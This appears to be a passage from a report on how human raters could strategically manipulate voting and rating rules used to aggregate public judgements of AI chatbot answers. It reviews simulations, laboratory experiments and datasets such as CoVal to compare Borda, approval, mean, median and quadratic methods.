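An example with 150 raters and three options illustrates the Borda count's 25 per cent threshold. Suppose 30 raters (20 per cent) share the ranking A, B, C and the other 120 are spread evenly over the six possible rankings. A leads B by 180 points to 150, but if the 60 raters who prefer B to A all report B, C, A, B wins by 170 to 160. If 60 raters (40 per cent) share the ranking and the other 90 are spread evenly, only 45 prefer B to A, and A still wins by 195 to 165 if they all report B, C, A.

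Durand then tested the predictions on film ratings from Netflix, with between three and eleven films in each election. Groups could manipulate instant runoff in fewer than 12 per cent of cases however many films there were, while the Borda count became more manipulable as films were added. Local elections in the United States were much harder to manipulate overall, but the order of the rules from most to least manipulable was nearly the same. The Borda count is therefore not representative of ranking methods in general, especially when there are many options.

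Durand leaves out approval and ratings. His model generates only rankings, which do not show how many options each rater would accept. In the first version of the example, no group could manipulate an approval count if everyone accepted one option, but a group could if everyone accepted two.

### Single raters and coalitions

Saari (1990), in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, came to a very different conclusion about the Borda count. He found that, with three candidates, Borda was the least susceptible to manipulation by small groups of the rules he compared, which included plurality and approval voting. With more candidates the best rule changes, but Borda always does fairly well.

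Saari assumed that every ranking is equally likely, and a calculation on the same assumption suggests why the size of the group matters so much. Suppose 100 raters judge three options, A, B and C, and half accept only their favourite while half accept their top two. The typical gap between A and B, measured by its standard deviation, is about 14 points under the Borda count and 8 marks under approval. One dishonest rater can change the gap by at most one point or one mark, so she is less likely to change the result under Borda.

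Now suppose that all 50 or so raters who prefer A to B act together. Under the Borda count, two-thirds of them can each add a point to A's lead, for a total of about 33 points, or 2.4 times the typical gap. Under approval, only a third can add a mark, because the rest already accept A and reject B, or already accept all they can without helping B. The total is 17 marks, or twice the typical gap. Borda is now slightly easier to manipulate than approval, if we ignore the chance that C wins.

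The number of manipulators does not explain every disagreement. Holliday and colleagues also looked at single voters, yet Borda did badly when they measured a voter's average gain.

Another approach compares rules case by case, without deciding how likely each case is. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, call one rule more manipulable than another if a single voter can manipulate it in every case where a single voter can manipulate the other, and in some further cases. Despite its title, the paper compares versions of approval only with one another, and versions of the Borda count only with one another.

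In their versions of approval, every voter must mark exactly k candidates, and the marks go to her top k if she is honest. This avoids the problem of the honest threshold, but it also removes the main way of manipulating real approval voting, because a voter can't withdraw a mark without giving it to someone else. Two small examples, with ties broken alphabetically, show why the versions cannot be put in order:

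| Honest rankings of three voters | One mark each | Two marks each |
|---|---|---|
| All three: B, A, C | B wins, and everyone is content | A wins a tie with B, but any voter can make B win by marking C instead of A |
| B, C, A; A, B, C; and C, B, A | A wins a three-way tie, but the third voter can make B win by marking B | B wins, and no single voter can gain by lying |

Teplova and Ianovski prove that the measure never ranks a version with fewer marks as more or less manipulable than one with more. The same holds for versions of the Borda count that give points only to a voter's top k candidates, except in some cases with two voters. They conclude that the measure is unsuitable for voting. They also think it a stretch to generalise from a simulation with, say, four voters and five candidates where every ranking is equally likely.

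### Information and responses

The groups in these simulations know how everyone else will vote, but they rarely need a complicated plan. Green-Armytage tested a simple one, in which everyone who prefers a challenger to the winner puts the challenger first and the winner last. Across his eight voting rules, this worked in about 94 per cent of manipulable elections in two mathematical models and 97 per cent in data from American surveys. It worked in less than 90 per cent only under instant runoff and two-round voting. With approval sets or ratings, the best plan is always to give the challenger full support and everyone else none.

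A rater deciding which options to approve needs to know more than the names of a winner and a challenger, but she does not need to see individual ballots. LeGrand studies a system in which each voter submits ratings and a strategy, and a computer votes on her behalf over repeated rounds. The strategy uses only her ratings, her previous ballot and the current totals. A human rater would have the same information in a consultation that published a running count.

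LeGrand's system also lets everyone respond, unlike the usual count. If every panel member starts from the honest marks and follows Laslier's leader rule, they all accept only their favourite. B, the majority's favourite, then wins, and nobody has a reason to change after that. By the usual count, this panel is still manipulable.

Voters who respond to each other's votes do not always settle on a final vote. In the earlier panel of ten, C wins by four marks to three when the supporters of A and B stop marking each other's favourite. Suppose C's four supporters are indifferent between A and B, and the computer updates the totals only after everyone has voted. The supporters of A and B then restore those marks to stop C, and A and B lead with six each. In the next round they remove the marks again, so whether C wins depends on when the voting stops.

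*Voter coordination in elections* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2023) argues for approval voting, based on a study of how voters coordinate in large elections with three candidates. This is compatible with approval scoring poorly when only one group votes strategically, because the two kinds of study cover different situations.

### Small panels judging AI responses

The surveys behind these results typically had a thousand or more respondents, and the mathematical models of Green-Armytage and colleagues had 99 voters. The number of voters can change the results considerably. When every ranking is equally likely, large electorates produce near-ties, and groups can manipulate most rules almost every time. With nine voters, the scores were closer to those from the surveys. On a panel of five, one person is a fifth of the electorate and exact ties are common, so the tie-breaking rule may matter as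 much as the voting rule.

The assumption that a whole group coordinates perfectly is more realistic for a small panel than for a large election, because Joan needs to persuade only Karim, while coordinating thousands of strangers would take a campaign. Paid annotators who never meet could hardly coordinate, so the figures for single raters are more relevant to them.

Opinions about politicians and films also do not show how much raters agree about AI responses. Durand's model suggests that if almost everyone prefers the same answer, groups can seldom manipulate the result under most rules. But a developer is most likely to consult the public on questions that divide people, such as assisted dying, where manipulation is easier.

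Green-Armytage and colleagues stress that they measure how often manipulation is possible, and that finding out how often it happens is much harder. They also assume a single winner, so their figures for approval do not apply when a developer uses a quota rule only to draw up a list of permitted answers.

The assumption about honest approval also fits AI feedback badly, because a rater who accepts every answer at or above her own average will always accept at least one, even if all four reveal a private address. Researchers could avoid this by running the simulations on data in which the same people ranked the responses and marked the unacceptable ones, as OpenAI's annotators did for CoVal. They would still have to assume that the marks were honest.

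## Experiments and trial elections with human voters

In simulations, an election counts as manipulable if some group could change the result, even if nobody in the group would notice the opportunity. To find out whether people take such opportunities, researchers need to know what each voter really wants. In a laboratory, they can set these preferences by paying participants according to which option wins.

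### Laboratory elections with one winner

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) reports on elections with 734 students in Lille, Montreal and Paris. Groups of about 21 or 63 chose among five candidates on a line from 0 to 20: a centrist at 10, two moderates at 6 and 14, and two extremists at 1 and 19. Each participant also had a position on the line and could earn 20 euros (or Canadian dollars) minus their distance from the winner. Each group voted four times in a row under one rule, without talking, and saw every candidate's score after each vote.

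Under plurality voting, participants soon abandoned weak candidates. In the first election 69 per cent voted for the candidate nearest to them, but by the fourth only 45 per cent did. By then, 80 per cent of votes were consistent with simply choosing the nearer of the two leading candidates.

Six groups also used approval voting. Laslier's leader rule, under which voters decide whether to approve each candidate by comparing that candidate with the expected winner, correctly predicted about 87 per cent of their decisions. The figure hardly changed over the four elections, so participants did not seem to need practice.

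This is weaker evidence of strategy than it looks, because many honest approval sets would also fit the prediction. When the centrist leads and a moderate is second, the leader rule gives a clear answer in 102 cases. If all 21 participants ignored the standings and honestly approved every candidate worth at least their own average payoff, they would still match the rule in 86 of those cases (84 per cent). The two standards differ most for people near the centre. Someone at position 10 earns 20 euros if the centrist wins and 16 if either moderate does, and her average over all five candidates is 14.80. She would approve all three under the honest standard, but only the centrist under the leader rule. Blais and colleagues themselves suspect that simple rules of thumb would predict the approvals about as well.

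The experiment gives clearer evidence about lies that reverse a voter's true order. Under approval voting, participants accepted a candidate while rejecting one they liked better in 78 of 5,040 pairs, or 1.5 per cent. An approval ballot can separate at most six of the ten pairs of candidates, so the rate among the pairs that ballots did separate was at least 2.6 per cent. In the four groups that used instant runoff, participants reversed their true order in 300 of 2,986 pairs, or 10 per cent. Some of these reversals may have been mistakes, since ranking five candidates takes more care than marking a few. Blais and colleagues did not work out which rankings would have been best for each participant, so their results do not show how many were tactical.

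Under instant runoff, these groups also never took the chance to elect the centrist, who lost all 16 elections even though a majority of participants preferred him to each of the other candidates. If the moderate at position 6 was going to win, the 12 participants at positions 9 to 20 would all have earned more from the centrist, and they could have elected him immediately by ranking him first. All 16 elections would therefore usually be counted as manipulable. These participants could have seen from earlier results that the centrist kept losing, but they could not talk to each other, and those closest to the other moderate would have had to rank the centrist above their favourite.

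Two-round elections gave participants a similar problem. Someone at position 7 earns 19 euros if the nearer moderate wins, 17 if the centrist does and 13 if the other moderate does. A second round between the two moderates is about even, so it is worth 16 euros to her on average. The centrist should win any second round he reaches, which is worth 17. She therefore does best to vote for the centrist, but 80 per cent of participants at this position or its mirror image voted for their favourite.

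Blais and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple, and otherwise use rules of thumb or vote honestly. This is a disadvantage for approval sets if the aim is to discourage manipulation, because a strategic voter only has to move her threshold to just above or just below the leading candidate.

### Failed attempts to manipulate the Borda count

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count in the laboratory, using a model that sorts people by how many steps ahead they reason about what others will do. Participants voted honestly most often under plurality, less often under approval and least often under the Borda count. The same order held for how often they cast the vote that served them best. Butler and Lin (2020), in *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval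 Voting System*, report that Bassi's participants were students at New York University, and take the results to suggest that plurality is less manipulable than approval.

A method can come first on both measures because an honest vote is often also the best one. Under plurality, a voter whose favourite is one of the two leading candidates has no reason to vote for anyone else. Under approval voting, she must also decide which other candidates to approve, and the best choice depends on how she expects others to vote.

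Participants misreported their rankings more under the Borda count than under the other rules, but did not find the rankings that would have served them best. If people rating AI behaviour did the same, the developer would lose information about what they think, even though the raters would gain little from misreporting.

However, people do not always bury rivals when they can. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, found surprisingly low rates of manipulation under the Borda count, even among participants who knew they had better information than others about the group's preferences. The rates rose significantly when participants also knew how the others had voted. Joan may know that Lena prefers B to A without knowing whether Lena will rank A second or bury it. If Joan can see Lena's ballot, she can add up the points to work out how her own ballot would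 affect the result.

Bassi's comparison and Kube and Puppe's result are compatible, because a rule can produce more misreporting than its rivals while most people still report honestly when they have to guess how others will vote. In Bassi's experiment, approval did better than the Borda count but worse than plurality, which collects the least information of the three, so the two results together don't support calling approval the safest format in every respect.

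### Exaggerated numbers under the mean

In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) asked groups to set the quantity of a public good by taking the mean of their votes. They gave participants known preferences and looked for misreporting. In theory, almost everyone should report one end of the scale under this rule. Participants exaggerated, but only mildly, and the results fell between the honest mean and the fully strategic one.

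A later experiment with more dimensions found much more exaggeration. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, put 120 participants in Karlsruhe into groups of five. Each group divided 100 units of money among three public projects, and each member earned more the closer the result was to her own ideal division. Half the groups used the mean and half used a version of the median. For each set of preferences, members voted five times knowing only their own ideals, then three times knowing everyone's. This gave 2,880 individual reports.

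Excluding one role in which honesty was the best strategy, 21 per cent of reports under the mean rule were honest in the first round without information about the others, and 2 per cent were by the fifth. Puppe and Rollmann compared the reports with an equilibrium in which participants in 18 of the 20 roles give all 100 units to a single project. Thirty-six per cent of reports matched the equilibrium exactly and 49 per cent came within 10 per cent of it. These figures are the experiment's closest measure of how many reports were extreme, but they miss participants who chose the wrong extreme.

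Participants exaggerated most successfully when they only had to give everything to their favourite project. In one set of preferences, two of the five members had to give everything to another project because their favourite was already getting too much. Only 11 per cent of reports in that case matched the equilibrium, but 28 per cent were best replies to the previous result, so some participants were adjusting to what they saw without working out the whole game.

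The collective result can change little even if individual reports change a lot. In the first set of preferences, the honest mean gives the three projects 23, 22.6 and 54.4 units, while the equilibrium gives them 20, 20 and 60. Across the four sets, the equilibrium allocates only 2 to 5.6 of the 100 units differently from the honest mean. Exaggeration by people who want more of a project offsets much of the exaggeration by people who want less.

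Only 8 of the 288 results calculated with the mean matched the equilibrium. The others depended on who exaggerated, by how much and in which direction. A developer who takes the mean of ratings cannot assume that opposing exaggerations will cancel out, especially if one side is better organised.

### Misreporting when it does not help

With three projects, the separate medians may not add up to 100, so Puppe and Rollmann scaled them up or down to fit the budget. This gives some participants a way to manipulate the result. In the first set of preferences, the medians of honest reports are 10, 10 and 60, which become 12.5, 12.5 and 75 after scaling. One participant wants 20, 20 and 60. If she reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale to the 20, 20 and 60 she wants.

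None of the participants in this role, or in a similar one in another set of preferences, found the lie that would have helped them. The other participants misreported their preferences even though honesty was an equilibrium strategy for them and they had nothing to gain from lying if the others were honest.

| | Mean | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that exactly matched the participant's ideal | 6% | 19% |
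| Group results equal to the honest result | 0 of 288 | 39 of 288 |
| Average payoff per round (maximum 200) | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Results with full information that nobody could improve on without harming someone else | 65% | 89% |

Many of these dishonest reports made no difference. Under the median rule, 60 per cent of reports were best replies to honest reports from the rest of the group, although most of these were dishonest. Participants whose reports could decide the result were honest 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the others. When everyone knew each other's ideals, the gap widened to 42 per cent compared with 19. In a questionnaire, some participants wrote that they had misreported to irritate the others.

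A report counted as honest only if it matched all three of the participant's ideal numbers, which is a strict test. Participants also misreported by less under the median than under the mean, and their groups earned more. The median therefore protected the collective result better than the individual reports. A developer who wants only a collective rating might accept this. But a strategyproof rule is not enough if she also publishes the individual ratings to show what people think, or uses them to find disagreements between communities.

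### The same rules outside the laboratory

In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022), Puppe and Rollmann also tried the two rules on a real decision. They invited 510 students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to divide donations between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. They split the students into 30 groups of 17, gave each group 100 euros to allocate, and assigned half the students to the mean and half to the median. With only two projects, the medians always fit the budget.

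The researchers expected votes to be more spread out under the mean rule, where voters can gain by exaggerating, but found no significant difference between the rules on this or their other hypotheses. They conclude that strategic behaviour was much less common than laboratory experiments would suggest.

Several differences from the laboratory could explain this. Nobody earned anything personally, and people who like both projects have little reason to fight over the split. Each student voted once, without seeing how the others had voted, and could choose not to take part. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered most. But a consultation on chatbot behaviour might share all of them, so a developer should not expect the laboratory rates to carry over unchanged.

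### Trials beside French presidential elections

French presidential elections give voters a strong reason to think tactically. *Expressive Ballots for Voting Systems and Political Analysis* (Delemazure, 2025) describes a voter whose favourite candidate polls at 3 per cent and who considers supporting a tolerable candidate with a better chance of reaching the second round. Researchers have used these elections to study how people vote when given ballots that let them express more of their opinions.

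In 2002, Laslier and Van der Straeten invited voters in Orsay and Gy-les-Nonains to fill in an experimental approval ballot after casting their official vote. About 2,600 people took part, and they approved an average of 3.15 of the 16 candidates. Most people therefore approved more than one candidate, although their ballots could not affect who became president.

In 2012, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues asked voters to rate the candidates on different scales, including 0 to 2, −1 to 1 and 0 to 20. *How Voters Use Grade Scales in Evaluative Voting* (2018) analyses the results and reports that voters did not treat the scales as equivalent. If they had simply translated their opinions from one scale to another, the first two would always produce the same winner, because subtracting one from every rating lowers every candidate's total equally. Negative grades had a symbolic meaning of their own,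 and they affected some candidates more than others.

Someone who has never heard of a candidate might give them a 0 on either scale, for example. That is the lowest rating on the scale from 0 to 2, but the middle one on the scale from −1 to 1. An unfamiliar candidate could therefore do better on the second scale without anyone changing their mind or voting tactically. The same could happen to an answer on a subject that most raters know nothing about.

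### Approval elections in St. Louis and Fargo

In St. Louis, Missouri, approval ballots decide which two candidates for mayor go on to a second election. In the first such primary, in March 2021, about 57 per cent of voters approved Tishaura Jones, 46 per cent Cara Spencer, 39 per cent Lewis Reed and 14 per cent Andrew Jones. These figures add up to 156 per cent, an average of 1.56 approvals per ballot. At least 44 per cent of voters must therefore have approved no more than one candidate, since the average would otherwise have been higher.

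A voter in St. Louis has a different tactical problem from a voter in a single-round election. If she is sure that her favourite will reach the second election, her other marks can only help decide the opponent. She may approve a strong candidate because she would be content with either, or a weak one because her favourite would beat them easily. Approving the weak candidate would be insincere if she rejected someone she liked better, but the published totals would not show this.

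Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting by ballot measure in 2018 and first used it in 2020, to fill two seats on its city commission. Voters could approve any number of the seven candidates and approved a little over two on average. This is more than in St. Louis, but Fargo had more candidates and two seats to fill, so the higher average does not show that its voters were less tactical.

Fargo had held only a few elections with approval voting when North Dakota's governor signed a law in April 2025 banning it and ranked-choice voting statewide. Researchers therefore cannot follow a long series of elections there to see whether voters learned to approve fewer candidates, as plurality voters in the laboratory learned to abandon weak ones.

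### Why one mark does not prove a tactic

A voter who marks only one name on an approval ballot may be voting honestly, though critics of approval voting sometimes treat such ballots as evidence that people withhold support from acceptable candidates. Karim, for example, honestly approves only of A. Blais and colleagues mention a related suggestion by André Blais that many voters clearly prefer one candidate and are more or less indifferent among the rest. Such a voter can mark one name honestly and has little to gain from thinking about the others.

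Extreme ratings are just as ambiguous. A rater may give one answer 10 and another 0 because she wants to move the mean, because one answer is excellent and the other dangerous, or because she always uses the ends of a scale. A moderate-looking ballot can also be insincere. A voter who finds only one candidate acceptable may approve two others to keep out a fourth.

In the laboratory, researchers can identify tactical voting by comparing each ballot with what the participant would be paid for each outcome. In a real consultation, which lacks these payments, a developer could randomly tell some participants that she will take the mean of their ratings and others that she will take the median, then compare how many ratings fall at the ends of the scale. Honest opinions should not differ between randomly assigned groups, so if the mean produced more extreme ratings, the rule would be the likely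 cause. This test would still miss people who exaggerate under both rules.

Asking participants for a private rating before a binding one would also help, as long as they believed the private rating could not affect the decision. But an activist who expects the developer to read the private ratings has a reason to exaggerate those too.

### Giving raters a limited budget

On an ordinary agreement scale, a respondent can strongly agree with every proposal. Quadratic voting is meant to prevent this by giving each person a fixed budget of credits. One vote for or against a proposal takes one credit, two votes take four, three take nine, and so on.

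Suppose Joan has 100 credits to spend on two principles for a chatbot, and she supports them in the ratio 3 to 4. If her votes count equally on both, she does best to buy 6 votes for the first and 8 for the second, which cost 36 and 64 credits. On an agreement scale she might have given both the top rating. Her votes are proportional to how much she cares because each extra vote for a principle costs more than the last. If every vote cost one credit, she would do best to spend all 100 on the second.

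Two sets of survey experiments suggest that giving respondents a budget of credits improves their answers. In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to a quadratic survey or an ordinary agreement scale. They found initial evidence that the quadratic survey measured more clearly what the most strongly motivated people wanted. In *"I Can Show What I Really Like."* (2021), Cheng, Li and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. When participants had enough credits, their answers matched their behaviour in tasks with real incentives more closely than answers on a five-point scale did.

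These experiments mainly address careless or automatic enthusiasm. They do not show what a campaign would do if it had a stake in the result. If Joan is sure that the second principle will pass, she can exaggerate her support for the first by spending all 100 credits on it, which buys 10 votes. She gives up her say on the second principle, but she did not expect that say to matter.

A quadratic budget gives even less protection when the developer is picking one answer from several. Suppose Joan has 100 credits to buy votes for or against each of the panel's four answers. If she buys votes in proportion to how far each answer lies above or below her average rating, she gets about 6.7 for A, 2.2 for B, 2.2 against C and 6.7 against D, which puts A ahead of B by about 4.5 votes. If she instead spends 50 credits for A and 50 against B, she puts A ahead of B by about 14.1 votes, but also places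 B below C and D, which she likes less. Standardising the ratings rewards the same lie, because it also limits the sum of the squared scores.

### Stakes, information and repetition on AI panels

Laboratory participants know exactly what each result is worth to them. Joan may have to work out what she thinks about assisted dying while filling in the form, so her ratings could change for reasons other than tactics. Her stake is also harder to measure than a payment of up to 20 euros. If she sees the panel as an interesting way to spend an afternoon, she may behave more like the students in Karlsruhe who divided money between the garden and the workshop. A company whose product the chatbot might recommend has far more at stake than anyone in these experiments.

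The developer has more control over what raters know. Kube and Puppe's results suggest that she should not show raters the votes already cast, at least if she uses the Borda count. It is less clear how much she should tell them about the range of opinion on the panel. *The problem of the divided majority* (Granić, 2016) offers a design for testing this. It compares elections under approval, Borda and plurality in which voters either know the group's preferences or know nothing about them. A developer could run the same comparison with real chatbot answers, but she would need to vary what raters know about one another without changing the answers they judge.

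A panel that meets once is closer to the first round of an experiment than to the last. This matters a lot when ratings are averaged, because honest reports were still fairly common at the start and had almost disappeared by the fifth round. Meeting only once is less reassuring under approval voting, because decisions fitted the leader rule about as well in the first election as in the fourth. If the developer keeps the same panel and tells members how each vote turned out, they get the practice that the laboratory groups had. She can check for its effects by mixing in answers that the members have rated before and seeing whether their ratings have moved towards the ends of the scale.

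## Studies that collected acceptability judgements and rankings of AI responses

Several research groups have collected judgements of real chatbot answers in the same formats as Joan's panel. Participants gained nothing if a particular answer won, so researchers can't check their judgements against a known preference, as they can in laboratory experiments. But the data show how close the contests were and how easily one rater could have changed the result.

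### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, each with four possible answers, on subjects where people disagree about how a chatbot should behave. Participants ranked the answers, gave reasons, and could flag any answer as unacceptable. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset that OpenAI later released from the study.

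The company used the rankings to check its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI then drafted changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher proposed changes and a language model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

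No fixed rule led from the rankings to the final text of the Spec, so a participant who wanted to influence it would have struggled to work out which false ranking would help. False rankings could probably have had the most effect in the automated procedure, which selected proposals by their agreement with the rankings. In the other procedure, a coordinated group would also have had to invent convincing reasons.

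### A close contest over eating beef

One CoVal prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A lists the main considerations and leaves the decision to the reader. Answer B also calls it a personal choice, but argues against imposing diets on people. Answer C defends beef as part of many cultures, and answer D says that people should definitely stop eating it. Fourteen participants judged these answers, and each of them ranked the answers twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. The table gives the totals, with tied answers sharing the points for their places:

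| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who did not flag the answer | 13 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Borda count, personal rankings | 32.5 | 31.5 | 16 | 4 |
| Borda count, rankings by what is best for the world | 36.5 | 29 | 14 | 4.5 |

Suppose a developer used these judgements to choose one default answer, which OpenAI did not do. A participant whose personal ranking is B, A, C, D can make B win the Borda count by ranking A last, which lowers A's total to 30.5. If the developer instead picks the answer with the fewest flags, the same participant can break the tie by flagging A.

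Only the false ranking has to reverse her stated order, because it places A below C and D. Flagging A is consistent with that order as long as she also flags C and D. If she flagged only A, the developer could see that she had rejected an answer while accepting two she ranked lower.

Four of the 14 participants ranked the answers B, A, C, D. Any one of them could have made B win by ranking A lower or by flagging it, but none did, even though three described the question as very important. This is weak evidence of honesty, because no default answer depended on their judgements.

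Two other rankings look like attempts at burying. One participant ranked the answers A, C, D, B, but B would have won by 33.5 points to 32.5 if they had placed it second. Another ranked B first and A last. Both gave reasons that fit their rankings. The first participant objected that B ignored "broader societal impacts", and the second disliked answers that discourage people from eating what they love. If the developer discarded the first participant's ranking as suspicious, B would win by 31.5 points to 29.5, so trying to remove a tactical vote could reverse an honest result.

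The wording of the question affected the result more than any single ballot did. When participants ranked the answers by what would be best for the world, A's lead grew from 1 point to 7.5 points. Only three participants preferred B to A by this standard, and if all three had buried A, it would still have won by 31 points to 29. This fits Durand's finding that groups have fewer opportunities to manipulate when raters agree more, although one prompt is not enough evidence that this wording generally produces more agreement.

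A list of permitted answers would also have been safer than a single default. A, B and C pass and D fails under a majority quota, while only A and B pass under a four-fifths quota. No single participant could have changed any of these results.

### What an unflagged answer means

These totals count every unflagged answer as accepted, as Dong and colleagues did when they used CoVal to test their rules. But participants may leave an answer unflagged without approving of it. Of the five participants who did not flag D, one wrote that it "leans towards fascism", another called it "largely inappropriate and preachy", a third considered it biased, and a fourth complained that it left out important points. Only the fifth wrote that all four answers offered valid perspectives.

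If unflagged answers count as accepted, D has an acceptance rate of 36 per cent, but the comments suggest that only one participant in 14 approved of it. Both figures could be correct, because people may tolerate an answer they would never endorse. A developer can use the flags to learn what a chatbot must never say, but they are much less useful for learning which answers people would be happy to receive.

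The distinction also affects manipulation, because raters who honestly accept more answers can strategically reject more of them. A participant who ranks B first and honestly would flag nothing can instead flag the other three answers without contradicting her ranking. If the form had asked which answers she would be happy to receive, she might honestly have marked only B, and would have had no approval to withdraw from the others.

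A rating scale can distinguish tolerating a use of AI from approving of it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". A developer could have people rate chatbot answers the same way, but if she averaged the ratings, raters could exaggerate theirs to shift the average.

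### Criteria that only one person rated

In OpenAI's study, participants rated six criteria for each prompt and could also write their own, which no other participant saw or rated. Hitzig and colleagues used the ratings to calculate a score called CoVal-full. Each criterion's weight is its mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest total that any answer could achieve.

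The fourth root increases slowly, from 1 for one rater to 2 for 16 raters. A written-in criterion that only its author rates, with a 10, therefore has a weight of 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average. Two such written-in criteria together weigh as much as one that 16 people all rate 10, the maximum.

Suppose 16 people rate each of six criteria 5 on average. One answer satisfies all six and another satisfies five, so the first leads 60 points to 50 before the division. If one participant writes in a criterion that only the second answer satisfies and rates it 10, the two answers tie at 60, and she has cancelled the effect of a criterion that 16 people rated.

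Exaggerating a rating also has more effect on a written-in criterion. A participant who would honestly rate it 5 can add 5 to its weight by reporting 10. If she exaggerates by the same amount on a criterion that 15 other people also rated, its mean rises by about 0.3 and its weight by about 0.6, an eighth as much.

This weakness is an inference from the formula, and there is no evidence that any participant exploited it. Hitzig and colleagues removed criteria that were unclear, self-contradictory or irrelevant, but a clear and relevant criterion with an exaggerated rating would pass those checks. They describe the score as one possible method and invite others to find better ones.

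They also built a shorter version, CoVal-core, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and gives them equal weight. To test both versions, they recruited 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts, and averaged each answer's position across the rankings, which gives the same order as a Borda count. CoVal-full ordered 75 per cent of answer pairs the same way as the participants, and CoVal-core 76 per cent. Ignoring the size of the ratings when scoring answers therefore made very little difference to accuracy.

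Ratings still influence CoVal-core, because the researchers merged similar criteria, adjusted their scores and selected those with the highest averages. A 10 from a criterion's author, if nobody else rated it, is higher than an average of 9 from 16 people, so protection against manipulation depends on how the adjustment treats criteria with one rater and on the human reviewers. The developer could fix this by asking other participants to rate written-in criteria before using them.

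### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked for an explicit verdict on every answer, which avoids the ambiguity of a missing flag. For each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three chatbot answers as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the answers, including none.

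On 85 of the prompts (79 per cent), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer. Chua and colleagues argue that developers lose valid answers when they train a model towards a single winner. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

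In the same results, one participant could have decided the winner on any of the 85 prompts. A majority had accepted each of the top two answers, so each had two or three marks and they were never more than one mark apart. About half of the prompts ended in a tie, and on the rest the winner led by three marks to two.

If two answers tie with two marks each, at least one of the three participants must have accepted both. If she prefers one of them, she can make it win by withdrawing her mark from the other. If the score is three to two, a participant who accepted both answers but prefers the second can force a tie by withdrawing her mark from the first. The study did not ask participants to rank the answers, so it is unknown how many had such a preference.

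The developer could instead permit every answer that a majority accepts, as the researchers' argument suggests. This is a quota rule, so near-ties for first place would no longer matter.

The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence about Malaysian opinion than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If each participant had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers, and about 46 per cent would have had a tie for first place. The study found ties on 44 prompts, or 41 per cent. With three raters who accept most answers, near-ties are common even when the raters' opinions have no pattern.

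Chua and colleagues offer other evidence that the acceptances were meaningful, including written reasons that reflect different local perspectives. But a developer who wants to reduce the power of a single rater should first recruit more raters for each prompt, and also needs a fair way to break ties. When the researchers selected one winner for each prompt, the answers in first position won 57 times and those in second position won 36 times, although the answers in second position received slightly more marks (220 against 212). How the researchers broke the 44 ties could account for the whole difference, so whoever decides the order of the answers might have more influence than any rater.

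### Equal approval from opposing sides

On political questions, a developer may want an answer that both sides accept. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer in two steps. They first exclude any answer if another is better for one side and at least as good for the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores.

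The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, who stated their own positions on four of 20 contested issues and judged one chatbot answer on each of those four. Participants rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. In this report's terms, the averages of these scores are mean ratings. On every issue, at least one answer averaged above 0.60 with both sides. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met the definition of neutrality most often, on 60 per cent of the issues.

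The definition gives each side a reason to report less approval than it feels. The table applies the rule to the average scores across all 20 issues. It omits three answers that the first step excludes. The last two columns assume that a fifth of the conservative participants, with typical opinions for their side, give every answer the lowest rating:

| Answer | Conservative score | Liberal score | Gap | Conservative score after under-reporting | New gap |
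|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The balanced answer wins if everyone is honest. With the under-reporting, the answer written for conservatives wins, even though a fifth of them give it the lowest possible rating. Their low ratings make conservatives look hard to please, so the rule compensates by choosing an answer that the honest conservatives like much more than liberals do. Under-reporting by about 18 per cent of conservatives would be enough to change the winner.

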